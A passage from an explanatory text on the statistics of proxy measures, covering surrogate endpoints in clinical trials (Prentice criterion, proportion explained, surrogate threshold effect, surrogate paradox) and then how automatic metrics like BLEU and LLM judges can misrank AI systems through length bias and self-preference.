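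His example of breast cancer screening shows how hard the criterion is to satisfy, even in theory, because it places conflicting demands on the definition of the surrogate. Deaths from breast cancer take years to accumulate, so researchers wanted to count advanced cancers instead. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that women without such a cancer had almost no risk of dying from the disease. Otherwise, screening could save lives among these women without changing the surrogate. But the definition would also have to be narrow enough that women with an advanced cancer had the same risk whether or not screening had found it.

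### Why one trial can hardly establish it

Buyse and Molenberghs applied the criterion to a trial of interferon-α in age-related macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys sight. The outcome was losing at least three lines on a reading chart after a year. They asked whether losing two lines after six months could serve as a surrogate.

| | Placebo | Interferon |
|---|---|---|
| Early loss (six months) | 38 of 103 (37%) | 47 of 87 (54%) |
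| Later loss (one year) | 39 of 103 (38%) | 47 of 87 (54%) |
| Later loss among patients with early loss | 30 of 38 (79%) | 38 of 47 (81%) |
| Later loss among patients without early loss | 9 of 65 (14%) | 9 of 40 (23%) |

Interferon did harm, and the early measure showed the harm. Under the Prentice criterion, the percentages in each of the last two rows should be equal, and they are fairly close. The usual summary is an odds ratio, where the odds are the number of patients who lost sight divided by the number who did not. Interferon multiplied the odds of later loss by 1.93 overall and by 1.44 among patients with the same early result. The second figure was not significantly different from 1.

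A result like that can't show that the criterion is met, because a small trial will often fail to find an effect that exists. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 1.44, calculated from the published test result, is roughly 0.7 to 3.0, so the surrogate may have captured the whole effect or missed a tripling of the odds.

Comparing patients with the same surrogate value also undoes the randomization, a problem that more patients would not solve. In a trial like CAST, most placebo patients with few extra beats have fairly healthy hearts. Patients with few extra beats on the drug include some with badly damaged hearts, whose extra beats the drug has suppressed. If more of these drug patients die than the placebo patients they are compared with, the reason may be their hearts and not the drug. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) note in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* that causal inference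 methods can estimate how much of an effect passes through the surrogate, but only under untestable assumptions.

*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols*, a checklist for trial planners, calls the criteria conceptually important but "of limited usefulness in practice".

### The proportion explained

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin suggested in 1992 that researchers stop asking for proof of a perfect surrogate and estimate how much of the effect the surrogate accounts for. Their *proportion explained* is

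$$PE = \frac{\beta - \beta_S}{\beta}$$

where β is the treatment's effect on the outcome and β*ₛ* is what remains after adjustment for the surrogate. Odds ratios multiply, so the calculation uses their logarithms. For interferon, β is 0.66 and β*ₛ* is 0.36, which gives a proportion of 0.45.

The confidence interval runs from −0.30 to 4.35. According to Buyse and Molenberghs, ten times as many patients with the same results would have narrowed it to between 0.22 and 0.75. The interval is wide because the formula divides by the treatment's effect on the true outcome, which a typical trial estimates imprecisely. A trial that estimated this effect precisely would give a usable proportion, but it would also make a surrogate unnecessary for that treatment.

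The proportion explained isn't really a proportion, because estimates of it can fall below 0 or above 1. *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials* (Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues, 2002) reports estimates of 1.34 for a set of ovarian cancer trials and −0.94 for a schizophrenia trial, the latter with an infinitely wide interval. The measure can also be low when the surrogate is accurate. Suppose a treatment raises both the surrogate and the outcome by 10 points, and within each arm the outcome rises by exactly half a point for each point of the surrogate. The surrogate shows the size of the treatment's effect correctly, and anyone who knows a patient's arm and surrogate value can work out the outcome exactly. Yet the proportion explained is 0.5 × 10/10, or 0.5.

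### The relative effect

Buyse and Molenberghs replaced the proportion explained with two numbers. The first is the *relative effect*, the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate:

$$RE = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}$$

A researcher with a new drug could multiply its effect on the surrogate by this ratio to predict its effect on the outcome. For interferon, the ratio of the logarithms is 0.94, so the two effects were almost the same size, but the confidence interval runs from 0.20 to 3.15.

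The second number, the *individual-level association*, is the association between surrogate and outcome across patients, after allowing for treatment. It is the within-group correlation of the earlier sections. When Buyse and Molenberghs analysed the same trial using the number of letters each patient could read, the correlation was 0.75, with a narrow interval (0.69 to 0.82), and the relative effect was 1.45 (interval −0.48 to 3.39). The trial provided 190 patients for estimating the correlation, but only one treatment effect on each measure for estimating the relative effect.

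The relative effect also has to be the same for the next drug, and one trial can't show whether it is. In the linear equation, the relative effect equals *k* + *c*/α. Two drugs that act on the surrogate in the same way have different relative effects if one has a side effect that the other lacks.

### Many trials and two levels

With a collection of trials, researchers can check directly whether effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome. Molenberghs and colleagues describe a model for doing this. For patient *j* in trial *i*,

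$$S_{ij} = \mu_{Si} + \alpha_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Sij}$$

$$Y_{ij} = \mu_{Yi} + \beta_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Yij}$$

Each trial has its own control averages (μ) and its own treatment effects on the surrogate (α) and the outcome (β). The ε terms are what is left over for each patient. The model gives two measures, both between 0 and 1:

$$R^2_{\text{indiv}} = \text{corr}(\varepsilon_S, \varepsilon_Y)^2$$

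$$R^2_{\text{trial}} = 1 - \frac{\text{variance of } \beta_i \text{ left after prediction}}{\text{variance of } \beta_i}$$

The first measures how well a patient's surrogate value predicts that patient's outcome. The second measures the *trial-level association*, which is how well the treatment's effect on the surrogate in a trial, together with the surrogate's average in the control arm, predicts the treatment's effect on the outcome.

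The table gives the results for four diseases. Progression-free survival is the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies.

| Disease | Surrogate | Outcome | *R*² individual | *R*² trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian cancer | Progression-free survival | Survival | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Colorectal cancer | Progression-free survival | Survival | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Macular degeneration | Sight at 6 months | Sight at 1 year | 0.48 | 0.69 |
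| Schizophrenia | Symptom scale | Doctor's overall rating | 0.51 | 0.56 |

In macular degeneration, the early measure predicted treatment effects better than it predicted individual patients' outcomes. Molenberghs and colleagues suggest that measurement error explains this. Such error mostly averages out across the patients in a treatment arm.

These figures need some caution because there were too few trials, so the researchers mostly treated the centres within a trial as if they were separate trials. The macular degeneration figure comes from a single trial of one drug, divided into 36 centres with between 2 and 18 patients each. It is therefore evidence of how effects vary from place to place, but it provides very little evidence of how they would vary from one drug to another, which is what someone with a new drug needs to know.

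An endpoint can predict which patients will do better but barely predict which treatments will. Some patients with breast cancer receive drugs before surgery, and they have a pathological complete response if the surgeon then finds no cancer left in the tissue. Cortazar and colleagues pooled 12 trials with 11,955 patients to see whether this response could replace event-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or progresses or the patient dies. Patients with a complete response had these events at less than half the rate of other patients (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But treatments that produced more complete responses did not predictably lengthen event-free survival (a trial-level *R*² of 0.03, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.25).

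Buyse and colleagues explain how this can happen without any unusual biology. Patients with less dangerous tumours tend to do well on both measures, whatever drug they receive, and that alone produces a correlation across patients. Doctors also react to the surrogate. If they give stronger drugs after surgery to patients without a complete response, the arm with fewer complete responses gets more of them and may catch up on the reference measure.

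Critics of the pooled analysis objected that 12 trials were too few, that the trials compared very different treatments, and that the patients had several kinds of breast cancer. Some argued that complete response should count as a surrogate because of the association across patients. The three objections are fair reasons to doubt that the true trial-level association is near zero, but neither they nor the association across patients is evidence that it is high.

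### The surrogate threshold effect

Researchers can use the *surrogate threshold effect* to estimate how much a new drug has to change the surrogate before it is likely to help patients. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate for which the 95% prediction interval for the effect on the outcome excludes zero. A trial-level *R*² does not provide this threshold.

Suppose that in earlier trials of one class of drugs, each 1 millimetre of mercury (mmHg) reduction in blood pressure prevented an average of 2 deaths per 1,000 patients. Individual trial results were scattered around this line with an SD of 5 deaths per 1,000. The prediction interval for a new drug then extends about 9.8 deaths per 1,000 either side of the line. The threshold is the reduction at which the line predicts 9.8 deaths prevented per 1,000, which is 9.8/2, or 4.9 mmHg.

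| Fall in blood pressure | Predicted deaths prevented per 1,000 | 95% prediction interval | Chance that deaths rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mmHg | 2 | −7.8 to 11.8 | 34% |
| 3 mmHg | 6 | −3.8 to 15.8 | 12% |
| 4.9 mmHg | 9.8 | 0 to 19.6 | 2.5% |
| 8 mmHg | 16 | 6.2 to 25.8 | under 0.1% |

Even if a huge trial shows, with a tiny *p*-value, that a drug lowers blood pressure by 3 mmHg, the drug might still have a 12% chance of causing more deaths than it prevents.

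The threshold has an advantage over *R*² because *R*² depends on how much the drugs' effects varied across the earlier trials. If their effects on blood pressure had an SD of 5 mmHg, the trial-level *R*² would be 0.80. If the SD were 2 mmHg, it would be 0.39, even though the line, the scatter around it and the threshold would be the same.

These figures assume that researchers know the line and the scatter exactly. With ten or twenty earlier trials, they can only estimate both, so the real threshold is higher. Noise in the new trial's estimate of the fall in blood pressure raises it further.

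Molenberghs and colleagues checked such predictions by leaving out one trial or centre at a time. For a Danish ovarian cancer trial with 274 patients, the predicted effect on survival was 0.17 on the model's scale, and the observed effect was 0.14. The standard errors were 0.13 and 0.14, so the close match is partly luck.

### The surrogate paradox

The last column of the blood pressure table gives the risk of a *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment does harm even though it improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with better outcomes. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele distinguished three ways it can arise.

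**A harmful direct effect.** The treatment helps patients through its effect on the surrogate but does more harm by another route. This may have happened in CAST and in the milrinone trial, although neither trial could show what killed the patients.

**Confounding** occurs when a third factor makes the surrogate and the outcome correlate. Suppose that half of the patients are robust and half are frail. A blood marker is high in 80% of the robust patients and 20% of the frail ones. A high marker itself raises the risk of death from 5% to 7% in robust patients and from 25% to 27% in frail ones. But most patients with a high marker are robust, so only 11% of them die, against 21% of those with a low marker. A drug that gives everyone a high marker therefore looks like a success when judged by the marker, but it raises deaths from 16% to 17%. The drug has no side effects, so all of the added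 deaths are caused by the change in the marker.

**Effects on different people.** A treatment may improve a surrogate marker in patients whose outcome doesn't depend on it and worsen it in the few whose outcome does. Suppose that, in a group of 100 patients, 80 (type A) are unaffected by the marker, and 8 of them die whether it is good or bad. The other 20 (type B) die if the marker is bad and live if it is good.

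| | Type A | Type B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good marker without the drug | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Good marker with the drug | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Deaths without the drug | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Deaths with the drug | 8 | 20 | 28 |

Without the drug, 4 of the 50 patients with a good marker die, compared with 14 of the 50 with a bad one. Nothing confounds this comparison, because half the patients of each type have a good marker. A good marker saves lives on average and the drug improves the marker on average, yet the drug causes ten more deaths. Baker and Kramer's adenoma example, in which a drug prevents mostly the harmless growths, works in a similar way.

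Researchers rarely know the patients' types or all the confounders, so they can't rule out the three routes one by one. The multi-trial model instead estimates the risk of harm from past trials. If drugs of a certain class have sometimes done harm while improving the surrogate, for whatever reason, those trials widen the scatter around the line and raise the predicted chance of harm for the next drug. The accuracy of this prediction depends on how closely the next drug resembles the earlier ones. Before CAST, no trials had measured the effect on deaths of the kind of drugs it tested, so researchers had no data from which to fit a line.

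### A new class of cancer drugs

Checkpoint inhibitors are cancer drugs that block a signal restraining the immune system, so that it attacks the tumour. Researchers tested them with the same surrogates they had used for chemotherapy, progression-free survival and response rate (the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount).

*Evaluation of classical clinical endpoints as surrogates for overall survival* pooled 27 randomized trials with 10,300 patients. Arms with higher progression-free survival at six months also had higher overall survival at 18 months. But at every level of progression-free survival, arms on checkpoint inhibitors had higher overall survival on average than arms on chemotherapy. This is an offset between the two treatments, like the one from the hardbacks' boards.

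The drugs' effects on progression-free survival were weakly related to their effects on survival, accounting for 37% of the variation in them by a measure that adjusts for the small number of trials. In trials that compared a checkpoint inhibitor alone with chemotherapy, the figure was 45%. Effects on the response rate had no detectable relationship with effects on survival.

The usual explanation for these weak correlations is that an immune attack on a tumour looks different on a scan from the effects of chemotherapy. Tumours may seem to grow at first, because the immune system needs time to act or because immune cells crowd into them, and some patients benefit late and for a long time. Rules written for chemotherapy count this early growth as progression. *Correlation between surrogate endpoints and overall survival in unresectable hepatocellular carcinoma patients*, which found a weak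 relationship in liver cancer, suggests both this explanation and a second one, that many of the trials were small and short. The resulting noise in the estimated effects lowers the correlation between them even if the true effects match.

Kok, Cho and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of Progression-Free Survival Rate at 6 Months and Objective Response*, found in 60 trials that progression-free survival at six months was a good guide to survival at twelve within the immunotherapy arm. They did not compare arms. Such a model can help a company choose which drug to take into a large trial, which is the use they recommend. It can't show whether that drug beats chemotherapy, because it doesn't include the offset between the treatments.

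A study of liver cancer trials is harder to reconcile with the rest. *Progression-Free Survival Early Assessment Is a Robust Surrogate Endpoint of Overall Survival* concludes that progression-free survival works well as a surrogate for checkpoint inhibitors if researchers assess it early. It also finds that the relationship between progression-free survival and overall survival varied greatly between checkpoint inhibitors and an older class of drugs, and with the time of assessment. A better-chosen version of the surrogate might therefore work for checkpoint inhibitors, but researchers would have to test it in trials other than the ones they used to choose it.

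With these drugs, unlike the heart drugs, the main danger is missing a benefit. A company that judged a checkpoint inhibitor by progression-free survival could abandon a drug that would have kept patients alive.

### The case for surrogates

Trial statisticians still use surrogates, mainly because they shorten trials. In the trials of treatment after surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer, it took about 6 years for 20% of patients to have a recurrence or die, and about 13 years for 20% to die. Buyse and colleagues estimate that counting recurrences as well as deaths could halve the time to a result. If a drug works, women who develop the disease in the meantime could then get it about seven years sooner.

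The evidence for the surrogate in that disease is good. Eight trials with 21,480 patients gave a trial-level *R*² of 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00), although the analysis left out one trial that did not fit. Disease-free or relapse-free survival has also performed well as a surrogate in colon cancer, stomach cancer and melanoma, as has the time until the cancer spreads in localized prostate cancer.

Surrogates also let trials enroll fewer patients. A trial of finasteride for preventing prostate cancer would have needed more than 50,000 men to detect an effect on symptoms or deaths. Counting cancers found by biopsy instead cut that number to a third. Fleming and DeMets worried about this substitution because about 30% of men over 50 have a prostate cancer too small to notice, while fewer than 3% develop a fatal one. The drug could therefore have prevented many cancers that would never have caused harm.

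Survival is also an imperfect reference, because a long trial that counts deaths measures the effects of later treatments along with those of the treatment being tested. Patients whose cancer returns usually go on to other drugs, and if the control arm gets better ones, the difference in survival shrinks even if the tested treatment worked.

Drugs given after progression can also make a good surrogate less reliable. In advanced colorectal cancer, progression-free survival had a trial-level *R*² of 0.98 in 10 trials from the time when fluorouracil-based drugs were the only second treatment. In a later analysis of 22 trials, when doctors had more treatments to offer after progression, the *R*² was 0.46. Evidence for a surrogate therefore applies to a class of treatments in a certain period, and researchers need new evidence when a drug works in a new way or when patients who relapse have a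 new choice of drugs.

Many trials use surrogates without such evidence. Kemp and Prasad (2017), in *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*, argue that the use of surrogates in cancer research is widespread and growing, and often goes beyond what regulators' guidance allows. *Clinical endpoints in trials of metastasis-directed therapy in oligometastatic cancer*, a review of treatments for cancers that have spread to only a few places, found that progression-free survival was the main outcome in 67% of the randomized trials and survival in 13%.

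Fleming and DeMets would use surrogates freely in phase 2 trials, which test whether a drug has any effect and merits a larger, decisive trial. A wrong answer in phase 2 wastes money or misses a useful drug, but the larger trial can still catch a harmful one. For the decisive trial, they want the true outcome measured, except in the rare cases where earlier work has rigorously validated the surrogate. In breast cancer, the FDA grants accelerated approval based on complete response, a surrogate, but requires evidence of long-term benefit before full approval.

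*Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials* recommends a surrogate only if it makes the trial much shorter, smaller or cheaper, and says researchers should keep counting cancer deaths as a secondary outcome. The deaths come too late to decide that trial, but researchers can compare the trial's effect on deaths with its effect on the surrogate to help judge the surrogate for the next trial.

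## Automatic scores and model judges that rank AI systems

A team choosing between two AI systems can give both the same few hundred prompts, have a model judge score the answers, and pick the system with the higher average. But the judge may put the systems in the wrong order for the same reason that thickness does with hardbacks and paperbacks. The argument has four premises:

1. The systems are the groups, and their answers are the members.
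2. The judge's score is a proxy for the verdict of a careful human reader.
3. The judge rewards some features of an answer, such as length, formatting or phrasing like its own, more than those readers do.
4. Systems differ in how much their answers have those features.

If all four premises are true, each system has its own offset, and the judge can put two systems in the wrong order no matter how many prompts they answer. The first two premises describe what evaluators do, but the other two are claims about particular judges and systems and need data to support them.

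### Same prompts, few systems

AI systems usually answer the same prompts, whereas the African Americans and European Americans in the insulin study were different people. If a judge scores all poems generously, every system benefits equally and the error cancels. But a system can still create its own offset, as a drug can in a randomized trial, because it writes the answers. If one system writes twice as much as another on every prompt, sharing the prompts doesn't remove the advantage it gets from a judge that rewards length.

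Scoring both systems on the same prompts also removes some of the noise, so a gap in the wrong direction reaches statistical significance with fewer prompts. It takes half as many if the two systems' scores on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5.

The other difference is that evaluators have many answers but few systems, and each system provides only one data point when they compare a judge's ranking with a human one. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, compared five model judges with human votes on nine chatbots and found Kendall correlations with the human ranking from 0.17 to 0.89. They then modelled judges that made as many errors as the real ones, but at random. All five correlations fell within the range that random errors would produce. With nine systems, researchers can't tell from a rank correlation whether a judge has offsets or is merely noisy,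 so they have to compare the judge's scores with the human ones system by system.

### Agreement on answers and agreement on systems

*Instance-level* agreement is how often the judge and the human reader give the same verdict on single answers, or on pairs of answers to the same prompt. *System-level* agreement is how closely the judge's average score for each system, or the ranking those averages produce, matches the human one. A judge can have high agreement at one level and low agreement at the other.

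Suppose that systems A and B both answer 10,000 prompts, and that human readers and two judges pick the better answer each time.

| | Agreement with readers | A wins | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Judge 1 | 85% | 4,500 | 5,500 |
| Judge 2 | 60% | 5,200 | 4,800 |

Judge 1 makes only 1,500 errors, but they all favour B, whose answers are longer, so it ranks the two systems in the wrong order. Judge 2 ranks them correctly even though it is wrong on 40% of the prompts, because its error rate is the same whichever system the readers prefer.

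If a judge matches the readers with probability *a* regardless of which system they prefer, and the readers prefer A on a share *w* of the prompts, the judge picks A on a share

$$(1-a) + (2a-1)w$$

If *a* is above one half, this is above one half whenever *w* is. A noisy judge shrinks the gap between two systems but doesn't reverse it, given enough prompts.

*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) finds, however, that a judge that behaves the same way for all systems gives enough information to rank them when there are two possible scores, such as right and wrong, but not when there are three or more. Suppose answers deserve 1, 2 or 3 points, and a judge scores the 1s and 2s correctly but gives an average of only 2.6 to answers that deserve 3. All of system A's answers deserve 2. Of system B's answers, 45% deserve 1 and 55% deserve 3, so B's true average is 2.1. The judge gives A an average of 2 and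 B an average of 1.88, so it wrongly ranks A first. The curved proxy misranked the two publishers for the same reason.

Evaluators often check judges only at the instance level. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes a practitioner who uses a judge only if its correlation with human scores exceeds a set threshold. Such a rule would accept Judge 1 and reject Judge 2.

*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from real occupations, had experts compare pieces of work from their own fields, which took more than an hour per comparison on average. It also trained an experimental automated grader. The grader agreed with the experts on 66% of comparisons, and the experts agreed with each other on 71%.

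If the shortfall of 5 points is noise, using the automated grader on 70% more comparisons would make up for it. This assumes that every comparison has a right answer, and that each grader errs independently of the others and at the same rate on every comparison. Under these assumptions, an expert is right about 82% of the time and the automated grader about 75%.

The same agreement rate is also compatible with a large offset. The grader and the experts disagree on 34% of comparisons. In a contest between two systems, those disagreements could cancel out, or they could all favour one system and raise its win rate by 34 points. Comparing the grader's win rate for each system with the experts' would show which is the case.

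### BLEU and the rule-based translator

Translation researchers had this problem long before model judges existed. BLEU, a score from 2002, measures how many of a machine translation's words and short word sequences also appear in human translations of the same text, and penalizes translations that are too short. It gives no credit for "will not attend" if the human translators wrote "would boycott".

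In a 2005 evaluation of seven Arabic-to-English entries, human raters put one entry first and BLEU put it sixth. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, explain that English speakers had produced this entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six were statistical systems, which assemble translations from phrases found in large collections of translated text, and developers had tuned most of them to score well on BLEU. BLEU accounted for 87% of the variation in human ratings of how much meaning came through among those six, but 14% when the seventh entry was included.

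To check whether BLEU also misjudged fully automatic translation, Callison-Burch and colleagues tested Systran, which translated by rules. They built a statistical system to compare it with, and then a much weaker one, trained on 1/64 of the data, whose BLEU score was slightly higher than Systran's. Three people rated each system's translations of 300 French sentences. Systran's ratings were far better than its BLEU score suggested, so BLEU had ranked it below a worse system.

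That reversal came from an offset that favored statistical systems. They reproduce the word sequences that are common in translated text, and BLEU counts word sequences. Callison-Burch and colleagues recommend BLEU for tracking changes to one system or comparing systems that work in similar ways, but not for comparing systems that work differently.

### Outliers in translation rankings

Later automatic scores seemed to do well, correlating above 0.8 with human ratings for most language pairs. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) re-examined the results of a 2019 translation competition and found that a few outliers, mostly very bad systems, could produce much of the correlation.

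| Score and languages | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, English to German | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| BLEU, English to Kazakh | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| YiSi-2, English to German | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| YiSi-2, Gujarati to English | −0.57 | 0.82 |

YiSi-2 compares a translation with the original sentence instead of with a human translation. For English to German, it gave one terrible system a low score, but its scores for the other systems had no relationship with the human ratings. Simply deleting outliers can hide a real error, as it would in the last row, where the automatic score for one bad system was too high.

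Some apparent failures were probably due to chance. For German to English translation, BLEU had a correlation of −1 with human ratings of the top four systems, but a correlation of 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth, even though the two sets share three systems. Mathur and colleagues point out that correlations over so few systems are unstable, especially when the systems are almost equally good.

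They therefore also looked at 1,362 pairs of systems. In more than half of the pairs with a statistically significant BLEU difference of up to 3 points, the human ratings showed no significant difference. Even for differences of 3 to 5 points, raters judged about a quarter of the pairs to be similar in quality. In some cases TER, a score that counts the edits needed to fix a translation, was better for the system that people rated worse. More than half of each score's errors also occurred with all four of the other scores, so agreement between automatic scores is weak evidence that they are right.

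### Model judges compared with a human ranking

Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, tested how well model judges rank systems. They had 48 judges score answers from 63 systems to 500 prompts. Forty of the judges came from pairing each of ten language models with four forms of the scoring instructions. The other eight were reward models, which developers train to score answers the way people would.

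The reference ranking came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two anonymous systems and vote for the better answer. The best judge had a Kendall correlation of 0.83 with that ranking, so it put about one in twelve pairs of systems in the wrong order. The form of the instructions mattered almost as much as the choice of model. Judges that did well on an existing instance-level benchmark did not always rank systems well.

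To look for offsets, Gera and colleagues calculated how far each judge's win rates for a system differed from the voters', on average over the system's opponents:

$$B = \text{average over opponents of } (\text{judge's win rate} - \text{voters' win rate})$$

The analysis first allowed for an error that doesn't change the order of the systems. Many judges exaggerate gaps, so a system that beats another in 80% of votes may win more than 90% of the judge's comparisons.

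Judges and voters still disagreed widely about some systems. Most judges overrated Athene-70B and often ranked it first. Voters ranked GPT-4-0613, an early version of GPT-4, 27th, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. Judges whose offsets varied more between systems tended to produce worse rankings (correlation −0.56).

Most of the judges misplaced the same systems in the same direction, which noise in individual judges can't explain. The prompts might explain some of it. The Arena's own prompts and answers were not available, so the judges scored answers to a different set of similar prompts. If GPT-4-0613 happened to do badly on those 500 prompts, accurate judges would also have ranked it lower.

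### Length

*AlpacaEval*, a benchmark of 805 prompts, uses a version of GPT-4 to compare each system's answers with a baseline system's. GPT-4-0613's answers are also short, on average little more than half as long as the baseline's. When *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tried to remove the effect of length from the benchmark, GPT-4-0613 rose 20 places.

One experiment tested the effect of length by asking the baseline system to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. The concise answers beat the system's ordinary answers 22.9% of the time, and the detailed answers beat them 64.3% of the time. An evaluator could therefore change the system's apparent quality a great deal by adding one sentence to the prompt.

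Not all of that swing is an offset, because the answers themselves changed, and a detailed answer may be more useful. In the vitamin D research, Kilpatrick's group could add a known amount of binding protein to serum and see whether the test detected it, but nobody knows how much better a longer answer should be.

Dubois and colleagues' correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts. For each system, the chance of beating the baseline is

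$$P = \text{logistic}\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta L}{\sigma} + \psi\gamma_x\right)$$

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. θ is the system's quality relative to the baseline, Δ*L* is the difference in length between the two answers, σ is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function flattens out, so extra length makes little difference once one answer is much longer than the other. The last term accounts for the difficulty of prompt *x*. Setting Δ*L* to zero and averaging over the prompts estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long.

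After the correction, the concise and detailed versions of the baseline won 41.9% and 51.6% of the time. Some systems changed places:

| System | Average length | Original win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral model tuned by Snorkel | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% |

The evidence that such changes are improvements comes from Chatbot Arena. Across 38 systems, the benchmark's Spearman correlation with the Arena ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This evidence is modest, since the *p*-value for the increase was 0.07.

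The correction also needs answers of different lengths from the same system. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that if a system never writes both short and long answers, the data can't show how length affects its win rate. The regression then has to extrapolate to answers the system never gave. The paper suggests asking such systems for shorter or longer answers.

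A developer could also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and similar in length. The regression attributed the shortened answers' poor results to their length, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the original.

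### Judges and their own families

Dubois and colleagues also tested whether judges favour their own answers. They had three models judge the same systems against the same GPT-4 baseline, and two of those models were also among the systems being judged.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus's win rate | Mistral Large's win rate | Claude's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40.4% | 32.7% | 7.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 15.1 |
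| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 2.0 |

Claude's lead was almost twice as large with Claude as the judge and nearly disappeared with Mistral as the judge, as self-preference would produce. But no pair of systems changed order, even among the other systems, because the true gaps seem to have been larger than the differences in offsets.

Han and Kim's nine chatbots were a harder test. The judges scored 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, each with a user's vote, so judges and voters saw the same answers. The votes showed a statistically significant preference in 23 pairs of systems. The next table counts how many of these pairs each judge also had a significant preference in, and how many times that preference was for the system voters did not prefer. Cohen's κ measures agreement on single comparisons, scaled so that 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

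| Judge | κ | Kendall's τ | Significant preferences | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 23 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 23 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 19 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 17 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 14 | 7 |

In every reversal, the judge and the voters clearly preferred different systems, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the reversals. GPT-6 Luna did no better than random guessing on the pairs where it had a clear preference. It ran with its reasoning turned off, and Han and Kim can't tell whether that caused its poor results.

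More data would not have helped much. With Haiku or Flash-Lite as the judge, 25 verdicts were enough to find the voters' preference reliably on 22 of the 23 pairs, while on eight pairs it took 50 or more human votes, so these two judges were less noisy than individual voters. Sonnet, Opus and Luna failed to recover the voters' preference reliably on 6, 8 and 16 pairs respectively, even with the largest samples available.

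The offsets were large, but self-preference explains only some of them. On a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, Flash-Lite scored Google's systems 0.155 higher than voters did, and Opus scored Anthropic's 0.101 higher. But Haiku, also from Anthropic, scored Anthropic's systems 0.104 lower than voters did, and the largest offset for Luna, which is from OpenAI, was 0.245 in favour of Anthropic's systems. Gera and colleagues also found some cases of self-preference but no consistent pattern.

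The offset for Anthropic's systems affected the ranking. Voters put Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine systems, but the Opus and Sonnet judges each put it fourth, ahead of at least three systems that voters had ranked above it.

A common safeguard is to repeat the comparison with a judge from another company. In Han and Kim's data, this removed most of Luna's errors, because Haiku or Flash-Lite disagreed with them. But requiring either of those judges to agree with Luna left conclusions for only 8 of the 23 pairs, and one of the 8 was wrong. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed with each other on all 23 pairs, and both were wrong on one. Without human votes, a user couldn't have told which of the agreed conclusions were correct.

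### Other offsets

The instructions given to a judge can also create an offset. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which compares language models on marketing ideas, warns that instructions rewarding clarity, brevity and structure will favour models such as OpenAI's o3. The judges' rankings typically had a Spearman correlation of 0.35 or less with those of human panels, and changing the judge often reordered the models. Some of that disagreement may be noise, since the correlation would also be low if the panels found the models almost equally good.

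Two judges can also make the same reversal. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) scored telephone agents that received either no information about the caller or a fixed description of the caller. One measure, confirmation precision, falls when an agent asks for unnecessary confirmation. The study reports the human scores and their ratios to the judges' scores, so dividing the human scores by these ratios gives the judges' scores.

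| Scored by | No description | Fixed description |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Annotator 2 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| Annotator 3 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

All three people scored the agent with the description higher, but both judges scored it lower. Singh and colleagues say that the judges penalised unnecessary questions more heavily than people did. That would explain the reversal if the agent with the description asked more questions that only the judges considered unnecessary. But each average covers only about 40 telecom conversations, so the small difference between the judges' scores for the two agents could be due to chance.

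### When judges get the order right

Several of these results support the use of model judges. A judge with a κ of only 0.27 put 22 of 23 pairs of chatbots in the same order as voters did, and a corrected benchmark reached a correlation of 0.98 with the Arena. Averaging over many answers removes most of the noise, so poor agreement on single answers is weak evidence against a ranking.

These successes depend partly on how far apart the systems are. The original AlpacaEval win rates range from about 2% to 50%. Among the 15 leading systems, the length correction raised one system's win rate by 14.6 points and lowered another's by 4.9, so length bias had distorted the gap between two systems by as much as about 20 points. A distortion of that size could easily have reversed two systems whose true win rates were 5 points apart, but not two that were 30 points apart.

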